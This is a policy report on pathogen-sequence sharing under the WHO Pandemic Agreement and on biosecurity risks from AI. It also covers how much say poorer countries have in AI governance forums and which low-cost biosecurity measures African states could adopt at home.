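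Scientists can share sequences in many ways. Cullinan's report on the two models mentions GenBank, which anyone can use without registering; GISAID, a closed platform; and Pathoplexus, where scientists can choose between open release and a period of restricted use. If even one laboratory posts a sequence openly, a vaccine developer can start work without signing anything.

KEI would instead have governments require any manufacturer that registers or sells a pandemic product to have a binding agreement with the WHO on access to it. Nobody would need to trace where a sequence came from, because a company that designed its vaccine from one downloaded anonymously would have the same duty as a company that received a sample from Congo.

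This would be easier to enforce, but it would shift power to the governments with the largest markets. A company could ignore a condition imposed only by Malawi, but could hardly give up sales in the EU. A small country that refused to approve a vaccine during a pandemic would also hurt mainly its own people. KEI's plan therefore needs rich governments to impose costs on their own companies, which they may be reluctant to do when they are competing for doses. If they agreed to do so before an emergency, their rule would probably secure more vaccines than a contract that companies can avoid.

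Supporters of contracts argue that access still has value when outside sources exist. Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, said in November that "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A company may prefer a reliable supply of documented samples, especially if it needs to satisfy regulators and update a vaccine as a virus changes. Pakistan also argued that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return.

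Both sides are partly right, and how much leverage a country has depends on the pathogen. Leverage is greatest early in a local outbreak like Indonesia's and when companies need physical samples, but it shrinks once the virus has spread or someone has published the sequence. Governments could combine the two approaches by requiring contracts at the point of access and checking before sale for companies that avoided them.

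### Open sequences and AI safeguards

AI safety efforts could make this bargain harder. Open sequences let laboratories recognise a new virus, follow its spread and design tests quickly. AI can add to these benefits. Chan and colleagues describe a model that helped researchers design more stable versions of an H5N1 protein, and they say such tools could speed up work in several fields, including vaccines. But some of the same data could help a model suggest harmful changes to a virus.

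Leaving such data out of a model's training achieves less if anyone can download the data and train the model further on it. Some proposals would therefore control the most sensitive data at the source, in tiers that resemble laboratory containment levels. The table gives a simple example.

| Tier | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Sequences from plants, harmless microbes and most other organisms | Anyone |
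| Registered | Sequences from viruses that infect people | Users who identify themselves and accept the terms |
| Controlled | Experimental results that link changes in a dangerous virus to its effects on people | Approved scientists, who work inside a secure computer system and take away only their results |

The controlled tier would be small, since most biological data has nothing to do with dangerous viruses. It would mainly hold results that reveal more than a sequence alone, such as experiments that can show what happens when one letter of a virus's sequence changes. Tiers would also work better for new data than for old, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

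Delay is the main drawback for public health. If cases double every ten days and a scientist waits three days for approval, the outbreak grows by about 23% in the meantime. During a month's wait, it would grow eightfold. Public health laboratories would therefore need approval in advance, and basic outbreak sequences should stay in a tier that these laboratories can use immediately.

The African model already includes much of what a controlled tier needs. Users would register once and work on data in a secure environment, without taking the raw sequences out. The Africa Group designed this to protect countries' rights over their data, but it could also let database operators notice and stop suspicious use. However, if dozens of national databases held sensitive results, a thief would need to break into only one.

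The Pandemic Agreement leaves room for such controls. Article 12 calls for both traceability and open access to data, and requires PABS to be consistent with laws on biosafety, biosecurity and the export of pathogens. It does not settle which of these goals comes first when they conflict.

### Who would decide on access?

Under the federated model, the supplying country would have the strongest say. That respects its rights, but a small health ministry may not have anyone who can judge whether an AI project is dangerous. It might also approve a risky company that offers good terms, or refuse a careful university for political reasons. Database managers could decide faster, but they have no mandate to act for the countries whose data they hold. The governments of leading AI countries have more technical expertise, but they also have an interest in favouring their own scientists and companies.

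One solution would be to separate decisions about safety from decisions about benefit-sharing. A small international panel, including AI experts and members from supplying countries, could judge safety under published criteria. The details of dangerous results could remain confidential. The supplying country would set the benefit-sharing terms. An applicant would need both approvals, with a time limit and a right of appeal.

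Such a panel would still have to decide how to treat scientists in the supplying country. Suppose a Congolese laboratory produces data that the panel places in the controlled tier. If its scientists had to apply to a foreign office to study their own results, other laboratories would have good reason not to report their findings. Local scientists could keep access by default, provided their laboratory could store the data securely. Richer countries would probably have to pay for that security in many places.

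### Could suppliers be shut out of the models?

A country could share a sequence and then find that its scientists can't use the AI model trained on it. The developer might charge more than they can afford, or limit the model to well-known institutions for safety reasons. A country that leads in AI might also restrict the model's export. The problem is limited today because most leading biological tools are at least partly open, but it would become more serious if governments tightened controls on the most capable models.

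Filtering the training data can exclude countries in another way. A public model trained without data on viruses that infect people is safer but less useful to a scientist working on Ebola. If the developer offers a second model, trained with that data, only to vetted users, the countries with the most Ebola could end up with the weaker model.

PABS does not clearly prevent any of this. Article 12 names vaccines, treatments and tests as benefits, but does not mention AI models. Its options for research cooperation and technology transfer could cover models, but only if negotiators or the WHO put them in a contract. The Africa Group has asked for clearer rules on "derivatives", including synthetic products that companies develop from shared sequences. A vaccine designed with AI might count as a derivative, but it is less clear whether the AI model would.

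Tracing is also much harder with AI than with ordinary vaccine research, so KEI's doubts about it apply even more strongly. Chan and colleagues report that developers trained Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA. A virus genome of 30,000 letters would make up about one part in 300 million of a dataset that size. A permanent identifier could prove that the genome was in the training data, but probably not that it contributed to a particular drug.

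Benefit-sharing can avoid this difficulty if a developer's duties don't depend on how much one sequence contributed. The Cali Fund, which members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on in 2024, follows this principle. It asks large companies in industries that use genetic sequence data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, regardless of which sequences they use. This is a useful model for calculating contributions, but a weaker one for collecting them, because the payments are voluntary in practice.

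Training an AI model on PABS data could trigger the duty. The developer would agree to let approved scientists in supplying countries use the model at little or no cost. They could use it through the developer's servers, so the developer would not have to publish the weights. Supplying countries would need to secure this promise before sharing the data, because a developer can't easily remove one country's contribution from a trained model.

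## What say do low-capability countries have in AI forums?

In the PABS talks, countries that supply pathogen data can ask for access to AI models, but since 2023 governments have discussed the safety of those models mainly at AI summits, in a network of government testing institutes and at the UN. Experts also meet without governments, for instance in NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*.

Low-capability countries now attend many AI forum meetings. There is little sign that they have changed the texts governments sign there, and they have almost no power to block an agreement.

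| Forum | Members | Powers | On biology | Role of low-capability countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Voluntary declaration | Biotechnology is an area of special concern | Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU in the ministers' statement | Voluntary statement | Help with biological weapons could be a severe risk | The same three signed |
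| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed | Voluntary statement | Main themes were inclusion and sustainability | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal were among the signatories |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Voluntary declaration | Nothing in the declaration, but a panel discussed it | Many signed, including 12 African countries |
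| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine founding countries and the EU | Shares testing methods | Members can compare biological tests | Kenya was the only African founder |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Publishes assessments | Can assess risks from civilian AI | Experts have seats, governments don't |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion | Open to civilian AI risks | Every government can speak |
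| AIxBio Global Forum | More than 25 experts and industry leaders | Recommendations | Its whole subject | Experts from several poorer countries, no government seats |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists, mainly Chinese and Western | Joint statements | A 2024 statement opposed AI that helps design weapons of mass destruction | No government seats |

### How many countries sign?

Participation is easiest to measure at the summits, because most of them published a list of signatories. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been pushed to the economic margins. The counts below apply this definition broadly. They include every country in those regions except Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, and treat Armenia, Cyprus,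 Russia and Türkiye as European. China, India, Singapore and the Gulf states therefore count as Global Majority, although none of them is clearly low-capability.

| Text | Countries | Global Majority | African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| Seoul statement on safety science, 2024 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | 11 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention, as of July 2025 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
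| Africa Declaration on AI, 2025 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 | 45 | 12 |

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of Global Majority signatories rose from 12 to 45. Their share rose much less, from 43% to 51%, because many European countries joined too. Africa's share rose from 11% to 13%. The New Delhi figures combine the official list from the AI Impact Summit (2026) with two late additions, Costa Rica and Guatemala, from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

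Many of the countries with the most at stake in biosecurity are still missing from AI forums. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is fighting the Ebola outbreak, is on none of the lists from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi. Niger and Uganda, which both spoke in the BWC talks in August, are not on them either. Of the 14 Pacific island countries that Okolo and Raji discuss, only Fiji endorsed the New Delhi text.

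African governments are generally willing to sign declarations. According to Okolo and Raji, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came out of an April 2025 summit that Rwanda helped organise, about four times as many as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, suggest three reasons why poorer countries might miss global summits: they weren't invited, they lacked the staff to contribute, or the agenda didn't reflect their concerns. The African turnout fits the third reason best, since the same governments have the same small staffs wherever the meeting is. But a regional summit is also cheaper to reach, and nobody seems to have asked the absent governments why they stayed away.

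### From biological weapons to access

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley, governments said they were especially concerned about AI risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also commits them to work together on these risks and to bring in more countries. It welcomes help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity, but most of the text is about safety.

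The strongest language on biology came six months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using biological weapons. They referred to the BWC and to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep such weapons from non-state actors. They also planned to define when a model's abilities become too dangerous without extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

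The Paris statement has a different focus, opening with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals (AI Action Summit, 2025). Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the summit sidelined discussion of AI risks. Counts of the signatories vary slightly, but Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

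The New Delhi Declaration goes further in the same direction. It covers access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy use, but does not mention biology, pathogens or weapons. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. Its only passage on security calls a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" important and recognises voluntary measures led by industry.

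The declaration that governments endorsed at the summit does not mention the fear that AI could help create devastating new pathogens, though people at the summit certainly had that fear. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) can give a different impression, because it describes the declaration as cautious about AI risks and lists the creation of such pathogens among them.

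### Did developing countries push safety off the agenda?

The summits' move from Britain to India doesn't explain very well why their subject moved from safety to development, because the agenda began to change earlier. It widened in Seoul, where the ministers gave innovation and inclusivity their own chapters beside safety, and changed more sharply in Paris, where a rich country was still the host.

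The signatures don't fit it either. Eleven Global Majority countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Seoul passage on biological weapons. All but Nigeria later endorsed the New Delhi text, so these ten governments were evidently willing to sign texts both with and without strong language on biology. China, by contrast, signed at Bletchley and New Delhi but is not listed in the Seoul ministers' statement.

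The United States is a more likely source of pressure for weak wording, though this is partly a guess because the drafting was not public. eNCA (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The United States had stayed out of the Paris statement because it thought regulation could slow innovation, but it signed the New Delhi statement. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American endorsement showed that the agenda was one AI companies approved of.

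India's government said it had delayed the declaration by a day to collect as many signatures as possible. This hints at which countries had bargaining power, since a host who wants a long list can easily do without Fiji, but the absence of the United States would draw press attention. All countries can formally choose whether to sign, but if a reluctant power can get a sentence dropped by threatening not to, it has influence that a small country doesn't.

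### Crowded out, or made acceptable?

On a pessimistic reading of the record, development crowded out biosecurity. NTI's Greg Butchello warned before the New Delhi summit that the overlap of AI and biology was not getting the attention it needed. He noted that "Safe & Trusted AI" was at least one of the seven themes, and hoped that participants would use it. The heading in the final declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI".

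The optimistic reading is that a broader agenda brought in countries that would never have come to a meeting about catastrophic risk. Iran, Cuba and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi text, and all have held up language in the BWC talks. A sentence on biological weapons in that text might have restarted the argument over which countries may refuse exports to others. On this view, these countries may accept safety measures later, once they are used to cooperating on AI, especially if the measures come with training and equipment.

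In the declaration, governments recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use and adapt. If someone added biological tests or a simple risk assessment for new models, a science ministry with two AI specialists could use them without writing its own.

The pessimistic reading is still closer to the facts. If biosecurity had become acceptable to more states, the declaration would probably mention it in some milder form, and it does not. The number of signatories more than tripled from Seoul to New Delhi, but the 89 countries that signed the New Delhi declaration agreed only to cooperate on AI in general, not to anything about biological weapons.

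Biology did come up in the side sessions, including a February 20 panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026). A biosecurity specialist explained that governments used to control biological risk by inspecting laboratories and regulating the movement of materials. He said AI design tools have partly separated the risk from the laboratory, because much of the important work now happens on a computer before anyone orders materials. He did not think a single authority in Delhi could oversee all of India's scientific institutions, which are very uneven. He wanted the biosafety and information-security officers who already work in some of them to learn about AI.

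Another speaker worried about controls that go too far. The speaker argued that scientists with little money depend heavily on open-source tools, so treating openness itself as the danger would be a big mistake. The speaker preferred to assess powerful tools before release and give vetted researchers access to riskier versions for defensive work.

Neither person was negotiating for a government, but their proposals are more concrete than anything in the declaration, and they don't force a choice between access and safety. Training a biosafety officer in a provincial university, for example, is both capacity-building and biosecurity. Butchello similarly argues that research funders can require safeguards in the projects they support and also pay for those safeguards. Programmes like these could have fitted into the New Delhi agenda quite easily.

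### What do poorer countries want?

Advocates usually say that developing countries have different priorities in AI governance: access to the technology, the capacity to use and regulate it, and protection from harms that are already visible. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy matches this well. As Okolo and Raji summarise it, the strategy identifies four groups of risks:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that compete for water
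- system-level risks, such as bias and misuse of personal data
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of local knowledge

Biological weapons are not among these groups, nor are they among the main objectives of Podar and colleagues, youth advocates mostly from the Global South. Those objectives are safety institutes in poorer countries, a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, responsible use of AI for development, protection of human rights and less cultural bias in models.

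Some poorer countries care about AI and biology. The governments of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, for example, have signed joint statements on the subject and have also acted on AI independently.

| Country | Joint statements that it signed | What it has done on its own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Biotechnology risk at Bletchley, biological weapons in Seoul | A 2023 bill on AI and robotics, with "human safety and security" as one of five principles |
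| Nigeria | The same two | A bill that requires risk assessments but doesn't sort risks by severity |
| Rwanda | The same two | A national AI policy, and a summit on AI and Africa's workforce |

All three accepted that AI could help someone make biological weapons. As described by Okolo and Raji, none of the measures in the last column singles out biology. Both bills were still before parliament when Okolo and Raji wrote, and the Kenyan one came from a professional society, so it is weak evidence of the government's view. Similarly, NTI's survey of 141 countries found no national AI strategy that addressed biosecurity.

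These governments seem willing to support biosecurity when somebody else raises it, but they haven't raised it themselves. Signing a text that Britain or South Korea drafted doesn't show how much money or staff time a ministry in Kigali would give to the subject. Not raising it is reasonable for a government with a small budget, because AI fraud and misinformation are happening now, while nobody knows how likely an AI-assisted attack is. But the subject will probably disappear from a summit unless a richer country or an organisation such as NTI keeps bringing it up.

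### Who writes the text?

Okolo and Raji want Global Majority countries to help start new agreements instead of observing or joining after others have drafted them. They don't regard signing late as real participation.

By that standard, the best case is the Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI and human rights, which Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating. By July 2025 it had 16 signatories, none of them Global Majority countries, so these five may have influenced the text but were not bound by it. China, by contrast, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration even though one participant, quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, said Chinese attendance was "almost nonexistent" because the summit clashed with the Lunar New Year.

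India had the most influence of any developing country at the AI Impact Summit because it was the host and could set the themes, and it put access first. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, it also opened the event to 300,000 people, whereas Bletchley had been a closed meeting. But India is at most a borderline low-capability country, and no country that clearly meets the definition has hosted one of these summits.

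The declaration gave the poorest countries little, even on access. In it, governments "take note of" a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources more widely, but it promises no one a specific amount of money or computing power. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found that the week brought substantial investment but few binding commitments. Developing countries gave up, or at least lost, the language on biological weapons without gaining an enforceable benefit in exchange.

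### Technical groups are smaller

Far fewer countries have taken part in the technical work on AI safety. At the Seoul summit, the day before 27 countries issued the ministers' statement, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists them. None is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and Singapore is the only Global Majority country.

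This group led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which started work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also drops the word "safety". Kenya was a founding member, although it had not been in the Seoul group. It has taken part in joint tests that included Kiswahili.

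That role is modest but useful. A developer in California needs to know whether its safeguards work as well in Kiswahili as in English, and Kenyan testers are better placed to find out. Neither the network nor Kenya can order a developer to fix the problems that testers find. Only the government of the country where the developer is based can do that.

Few poorer countries help choose which languages, diseases or kinds of laboratory the biological tests should cover, and the need to keep the test questions secret doesn't explain why.

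### More votes, less power

The UN gives low-capability countries the most formal equality. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish assessments. At most two can have the same nationality, so American and Chinese citizens can hold no more than four seats between them, or 10%, which is far below the two countries' share of the AI industry. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

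Neither body can make rules for a company or a government. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) expresses hope that the two can propose safety frameworks and benchmarks that would "bind (or at least guide)" national regulators. Guidance is the realistic outcome. Both bodies also deal only with non-military AI, which leaves state weapons programmes to the BWC and could lead to disputes about dual-use research.

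The panel could still help governments that have nobody to assess the evidence. A health minister in Malawi who reads one company's warning and another's reassurance has no way to judge between them. An assessment by scientists from many countries would be more trustworthy than either, if it covered biology in enough detail.

NTI's forum has the expertise on biology that the UN bodies may lack. It has one working group on biological design tools and another on risk assessment and testing. NTI names 19 of the members, and about half of them work for organisations in Asia, Africa or Latin America, including universities in Jordan, Nigeria and India. The forum is better balanced by region than the network of institutes, but its members speak for themselves and can't commit their countries to anything.

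The International Dialogues on AI Safety have a narrower membership. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the BWC. They issued another statement in London in April 2026. These meetings can show that scientists in rival countries agree, which may make it easier for their governments to talk, but they were not meant to represent countries without advanced AI.

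Low-capability countries have the most seats at the summits and the UN, the forums where decisions matter least. They have few seats in the network that develops tests, and none in the US–China talks or the White House accord with American firms. The BWC is the exception to this pattern, because one state can hold up a paragraph there.

### Courting the countries without AI

Poorer countries have some leverage because the leading powers want their support, and China in particular has sought it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) proposes a global system centred on the UN, in which every country would have equal chances to develop and use AI and fair representation in the institutions. The report is a project of the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, and most of the contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes,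 though one of its two leaders is at Cambridge and some contributors are from Brazil and Sri Lanka. It also lists China's proposals, including a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

The case for such a system is serious, because AI risks cross borders and no country can control them alone. But the report also criticises "technology control" by unnamed countries, evidently referring to American limits on exports to China. A country that joins a Chinese-led organisation to get a fairer say may also end up taking a side in that dispute.

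Aspen Digital is more suspicious. It argues that Chinese firms, by offering poorer countries cheap AI and the infrastructure to run it, make them dependent on Chinese suppliers and give Beijing influence over their rules. It contrasts this with the United States, which cut its aid and did not sign the Paris statement. The criticism is fair, but Aspen Digital's remedy is for the United States to compete for the same countries with its own open-source models, which would also be a bid for influence. The United States was already seeking such influence in New Delhi, where it signed a separate declaration with India in favour of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

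For biosecurity, how the two powers compete matters more than which one wins. If they seek support by giving away ever stronger open-weight models, poorer countries will get useful tools, but everyone will lose some control over the dangerous ones. If they instead offer laboratories, training and supervised access to closed models, poorer countries will benefit and safety will improve.

Podar and colleagues believe that including the Global South would itself close a gap in the world's defences, and compare weak regulation to a leaky bucket. They cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, in which contaminated milk products made more than 300,000 children ill and 24 countries imposed bans. The comparison is good but supports a slightly different conclusion. The failure was in the country that made the milk, and importers could do little except stop buying it. Most low-capability countries are importers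 of AI, so what they most need from these forums is a way to hold exporters to account, which no forum has given them so far.

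## What can a country without advanced AI do at home?

Countries without advanced AI have little power over foreign AI firms, but they control their own laboratories, borders and research budgets. Hardly any have used that control with AI in mind. A survey of 141 Global South countries, published on NTI's *Risky Business* blog on December 5, 2024, found no AI strategy that addressed biosecurity. Only about 38 of the countries had an AI strategy at all, so the gap partly reflects a general lack of AI policy. The African Union's draft policy and the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, also left out biosecurity.

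Nobody seems to have repeated the count in the two years since. The count may also make countries look less prepared than they are, because a government can regulate dangerous research without mentioning it in an AI strategy. NTI's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), which scores 54 African countries, found that six of them (Djibouti, Malawi, Mali, Rwanda, Seychelles and Uganda) had an agency that oversees dual-use research, up from none in 2021. Dual-use research has a peaceful purpose but could be misused. If such an agency has staff, it will do more good than a paragraph on biosecurity in an AI strategy.

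### When should nearer problems come first?

In *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier*, Sarawagi and Namdeo (2026) of the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru attribute the silence to policymakers who see the risk as futuristic and spend scarce resources on more urgent problems. The researchers worry that rules will therefore fall behind the technology.

A health minister would be right to prioritize malaria, which is killing children now, over measures that help only if AI turns out to be dangerous, such as a national laboratory for testing chatbots. The case for putting malaria first is much weaker against measures that also prevent ordinary outbreaks and accidents.

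Suppose two measures each cost $100,000 a year, and a serious AI-assisted outbreak would cost the country $10 billion. The first measure has no other use, so it pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of such an outbreak by at least one in 100,000. The second also saves $90,000 a year by preventing laboratory accidents, so it needs to cut the chance by only one in a million. Nobody can estimate probabilities this small with any confidence, which is a good reason to prefer measures whose other benefits nearly cover their cost. Malaria nets may still be a better use of the money, because they may return several times their cost.

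Good backups and a rehearsed paper system would help laboratories keep working through a cyberattack, whether or not the attackers used AI. In June 2024 a ransomware attack disabled the information system of South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service for six weeks. Staff sent results on paper and by WhatsApp, and tests took twice as long, according to Daily Maverick (2026). Sarawagi and Namdeo count AI-assisted attacks on laboratory computers among the main risks where AI and biology meet.

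A country also loses by waiting when a measure gets harder to introduce over time, as built-in screening for DNA-printing machines does. A country that already has a high-containment laboratory should not put off securing it either, since its neighbours share the risk of an accident.

### Six measures in order of value for money

Governments have published very little about what biosecurity measures cost in poorer countries, so the order in the table is based on a judgment of what each measure adds relative to its likely cost.

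| Measure | What it needs | Likely cost | What it adds if AI risk proves small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point for warnings | A named official, a deputy and a phone that someone always answers | Part of two salaries | Quicker action on outbreaks, thefts and held-up orders |
| Inventory of laboratories and DNA-printing machines | Import records, a questionnaire and some visits | A few months of staff time | Officials know what to protect in a fire, flood or war |
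| Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen | A clause in purchasing rules | Little for the government, but possible delays for scientists | Protection against misuse without AI |
| Conditions on research funding | Risk questions on application forms, and people who can judge the answers | Training and reviewers' time | Fewer accidents |
| Law on dangerous pathogens and laboratories | Legal drafting, parliamentary time and then inspectors | Cheap to write, but inspectors are a permanent expense | Safer laboratories and grounds for prosecution |
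| Surveillance and sequencing | Laboratories, transport, supplies and trained staff | By far the highest | Earlier detection of every kind of outbreak |

A contact point comes first because it makes other countries' safeguards more useful. A German supplier that receives a strange order from an unknown company in Lusaka needs an official there who can say whether the company exists. The same official could vouch for a genuine but little-known laboratory.

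The official also has to know whom to call next, and an exercise is a good way to find out. In May 2026, Kenyan veterinary services, health institutions, laboratories, security agencies and county governments spent three days rehearsing their response to the deliberate release of an animal disease. Global Partnership (2026), an international programme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, reports that the participants found gaps in areas including diagnosis, coordination and communication.

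Only eight of the 54 African countries keep a list of facilities that store dangerous pathogens, up from one in 2021. A list of only high-containment laboratories would miss many of the places that store them. Uganda, for example, has collected pathogens through its disease surveillance but has few proper containment facilities, according to WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024). DNA-printing machines should be easier to find, because most countries import them. Uganda's tax authority already helps regulate imports of laboratory equipment, so it could tell biosafety officials when a machine arrives. The government should keep the full inventory confidential because it could also help thieves.

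At least seven African countries have an active market for synthetic DNA, and none of them requires screening. NTI recommends that governments require all buyers, including private companies, to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. A small ministry can't audit suppliers on another continent, but it could accept any supplier that the United States certifies under its November policy, for as long as that policy lasts. This measure has few everyday benefits and ranks third mainly because it costs so little.

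Funding conditions can build on forms that scientists already fill in. At a meeting in March 2024, Ugandan officials and scientists discussed requiring training on dual-use research before research projects are approved. The WHO's online course takes about three hours and assumes no previous knowledge, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, though reviewers will need more training than that to judge a difficult project. Butchello also points to the International Bio Funders Compact, a group of funders that build biosafety and biosecurity into their grants. Its help could matter a lot in countries where foreign grants pay for much of the research.

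These conditions don't apply to people who don't need a grant, so only a law can cover them. *Rethinking science diplomacy and global biosecurity* (Namdeo and Zhang, 2024) describes how advanced biology increasingly takes place outside conventional institutions, and mentions groups that have run do-it-yourself gene therapy trials since 2017. Uganda's technical experts wanted to find ways to regulate unchecked research by herbalists and amateur scientists.

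The BWC already obliges its members to ban biological weapons at home, but NTI found that only 14 of the 54 African countries had biosecurity laws or regulations, and ten had them for biosafety. A useful law would let the government license laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, inspect them and punish misuse. Ministries can draft it using WHO guidance based on the rules of a diverse set of countries. Passing the law can still take years, and the government needs money to enforce it. Without inspectors, licensing mainly burdens the laboratories that comply.

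A country with strong institutions can improve its biosecurity quickly. South Africa's score rose from 6 out of 100 in 2021 to 54 in 2026. Most African countries are improving more slowly, and the continent's average score is 14.9. The Brown University Pandemic Center (2026), which helped lead the index behind these scores, warns that African countries are expanding their laboratories faster than their safety and security oversight.

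Surveillance comes last only because of its price. It would come first if the measures were ranked by lives saved, and a country with almost no surveillance shouldn't wait to finish the other five measures before building it. Namdeo and Zhang cite a fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome from about $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, and a virus genome is far shorter. The remaining costs are mostly in getting samples to a working machine and having someone who can interpret the results. By 2026, 56% of African countries had nationwide sample transport, up from 19% in 2021.

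Some improvements need hardly any equipment. All but one of the 54 countries have ongoing surveillance, but NTI's regional percentages imply that only four analyse the data daily. A country that already collects reports could assign someone to read them each morning, which would cost much less than a new laboratory and might save several days in an outbreak.

### How a country can score its own gaps

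Few governments will know at first which of these measures they lack. In 2022 the WHO published a framework for managing biological risks and governing dual-use research, with a stepwise approach, checklists and case studies that each country can adapt. The WHO has since turned the framework into the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool (BRIET), which has one version for governments and another for institutions. According to UNIDIR, the tool takes users through a series of steps, calculates a risk score and identifies the most important actions.

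In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still listed BRIET as forthcoming. By April, Malaysia had used it at a national workshop with people from government, universities, research institutions and industry. WHO's *Malaysia advances responsible use of life sciences through national RULS workshop* (2026) reports that participants mapped the country's biological research, examined its rules, looked for gaps and assessed whether staff had the right skills. Their findings will go into a national report, after which Malaysia plans to write policies on dual-use research. It is too early to say whether the exercise has made any laboratory safer.

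Uganda's experience shows why self-assessment can be difficult. The country tried out the WHO's framework between October 2023 and March 2024, before BRIET was available. It began with a survey of 36 institutions, including ministries, universities, hospitals and companies. About 80% didn't know the framework, and more than half had a poor understanding of dual-use research. Yet 83% believed their own projects qualified as dual-use. Many worked on pathogens, so they may have been right, but if five in six institutions fall under the label, it is too broad to identify the few projects that need close review.

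A government may also want to raise its own score to look competent to investors, or lower it to look needy to donors. Outside experts can help to correct this through a Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of a country's health defences, but only 22 African countries have completed and published one in the past five years. The self-assessed score is probably most useful for tracking how a country changes over a year, provided the same people answer the questions in the same way. BRIET also covers biology in general, so a government worried about AI would need to add a few questions, such as whether anyone reviews a university's biological AI model before its release.

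The prime minister's office ran the Ugandan pilot, and the WHO report stresses the importance of having an agency with the authority to bring ministries together. Three workshops drew 160 participants. Canada funded the pilot, but the budget covered only introducing the framework and raising awareness, not putting it into practice. By 2026 Uganda was one of the six African countries with an agency for dual-use oversight. The pilot may well have helped, although no African country, including Uganda, had passed a law requiring such oversight.

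### What neighbours can share

Writing a model law or a training course costs about the same for Lesotho as for Nigeria, so small countries gain most from sharing the work. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, already does some of this shared work through five regional centres. It offers a legal framework that countries can adapt, certification standards for institutions that handle high-risk pathogens, and a training programme for biosafety and biosecurity specialists. Under its 2026–2030 strategy, Africa CDC aims to have African governments and regional bodies pay for at least 60% of this work by 2030.

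Many African governments have yet to make full use of this help. Twenty-one countries had biosecurity training programmes and 26 had biosafety programmes, but all were ad hoc and none was compulsory for everyone who works with especially dangerous pathogens. Only a national government can require laboratory staff to take a course written by Africa CDC.

Every country should also have its own contact point and be able to do basic diagnosis because, as NTI notes, travel and trade restrictions can cut countries off from regional help during a pandemic. Neighbours can more safely share rare specialists, advanced sequencing and courses.

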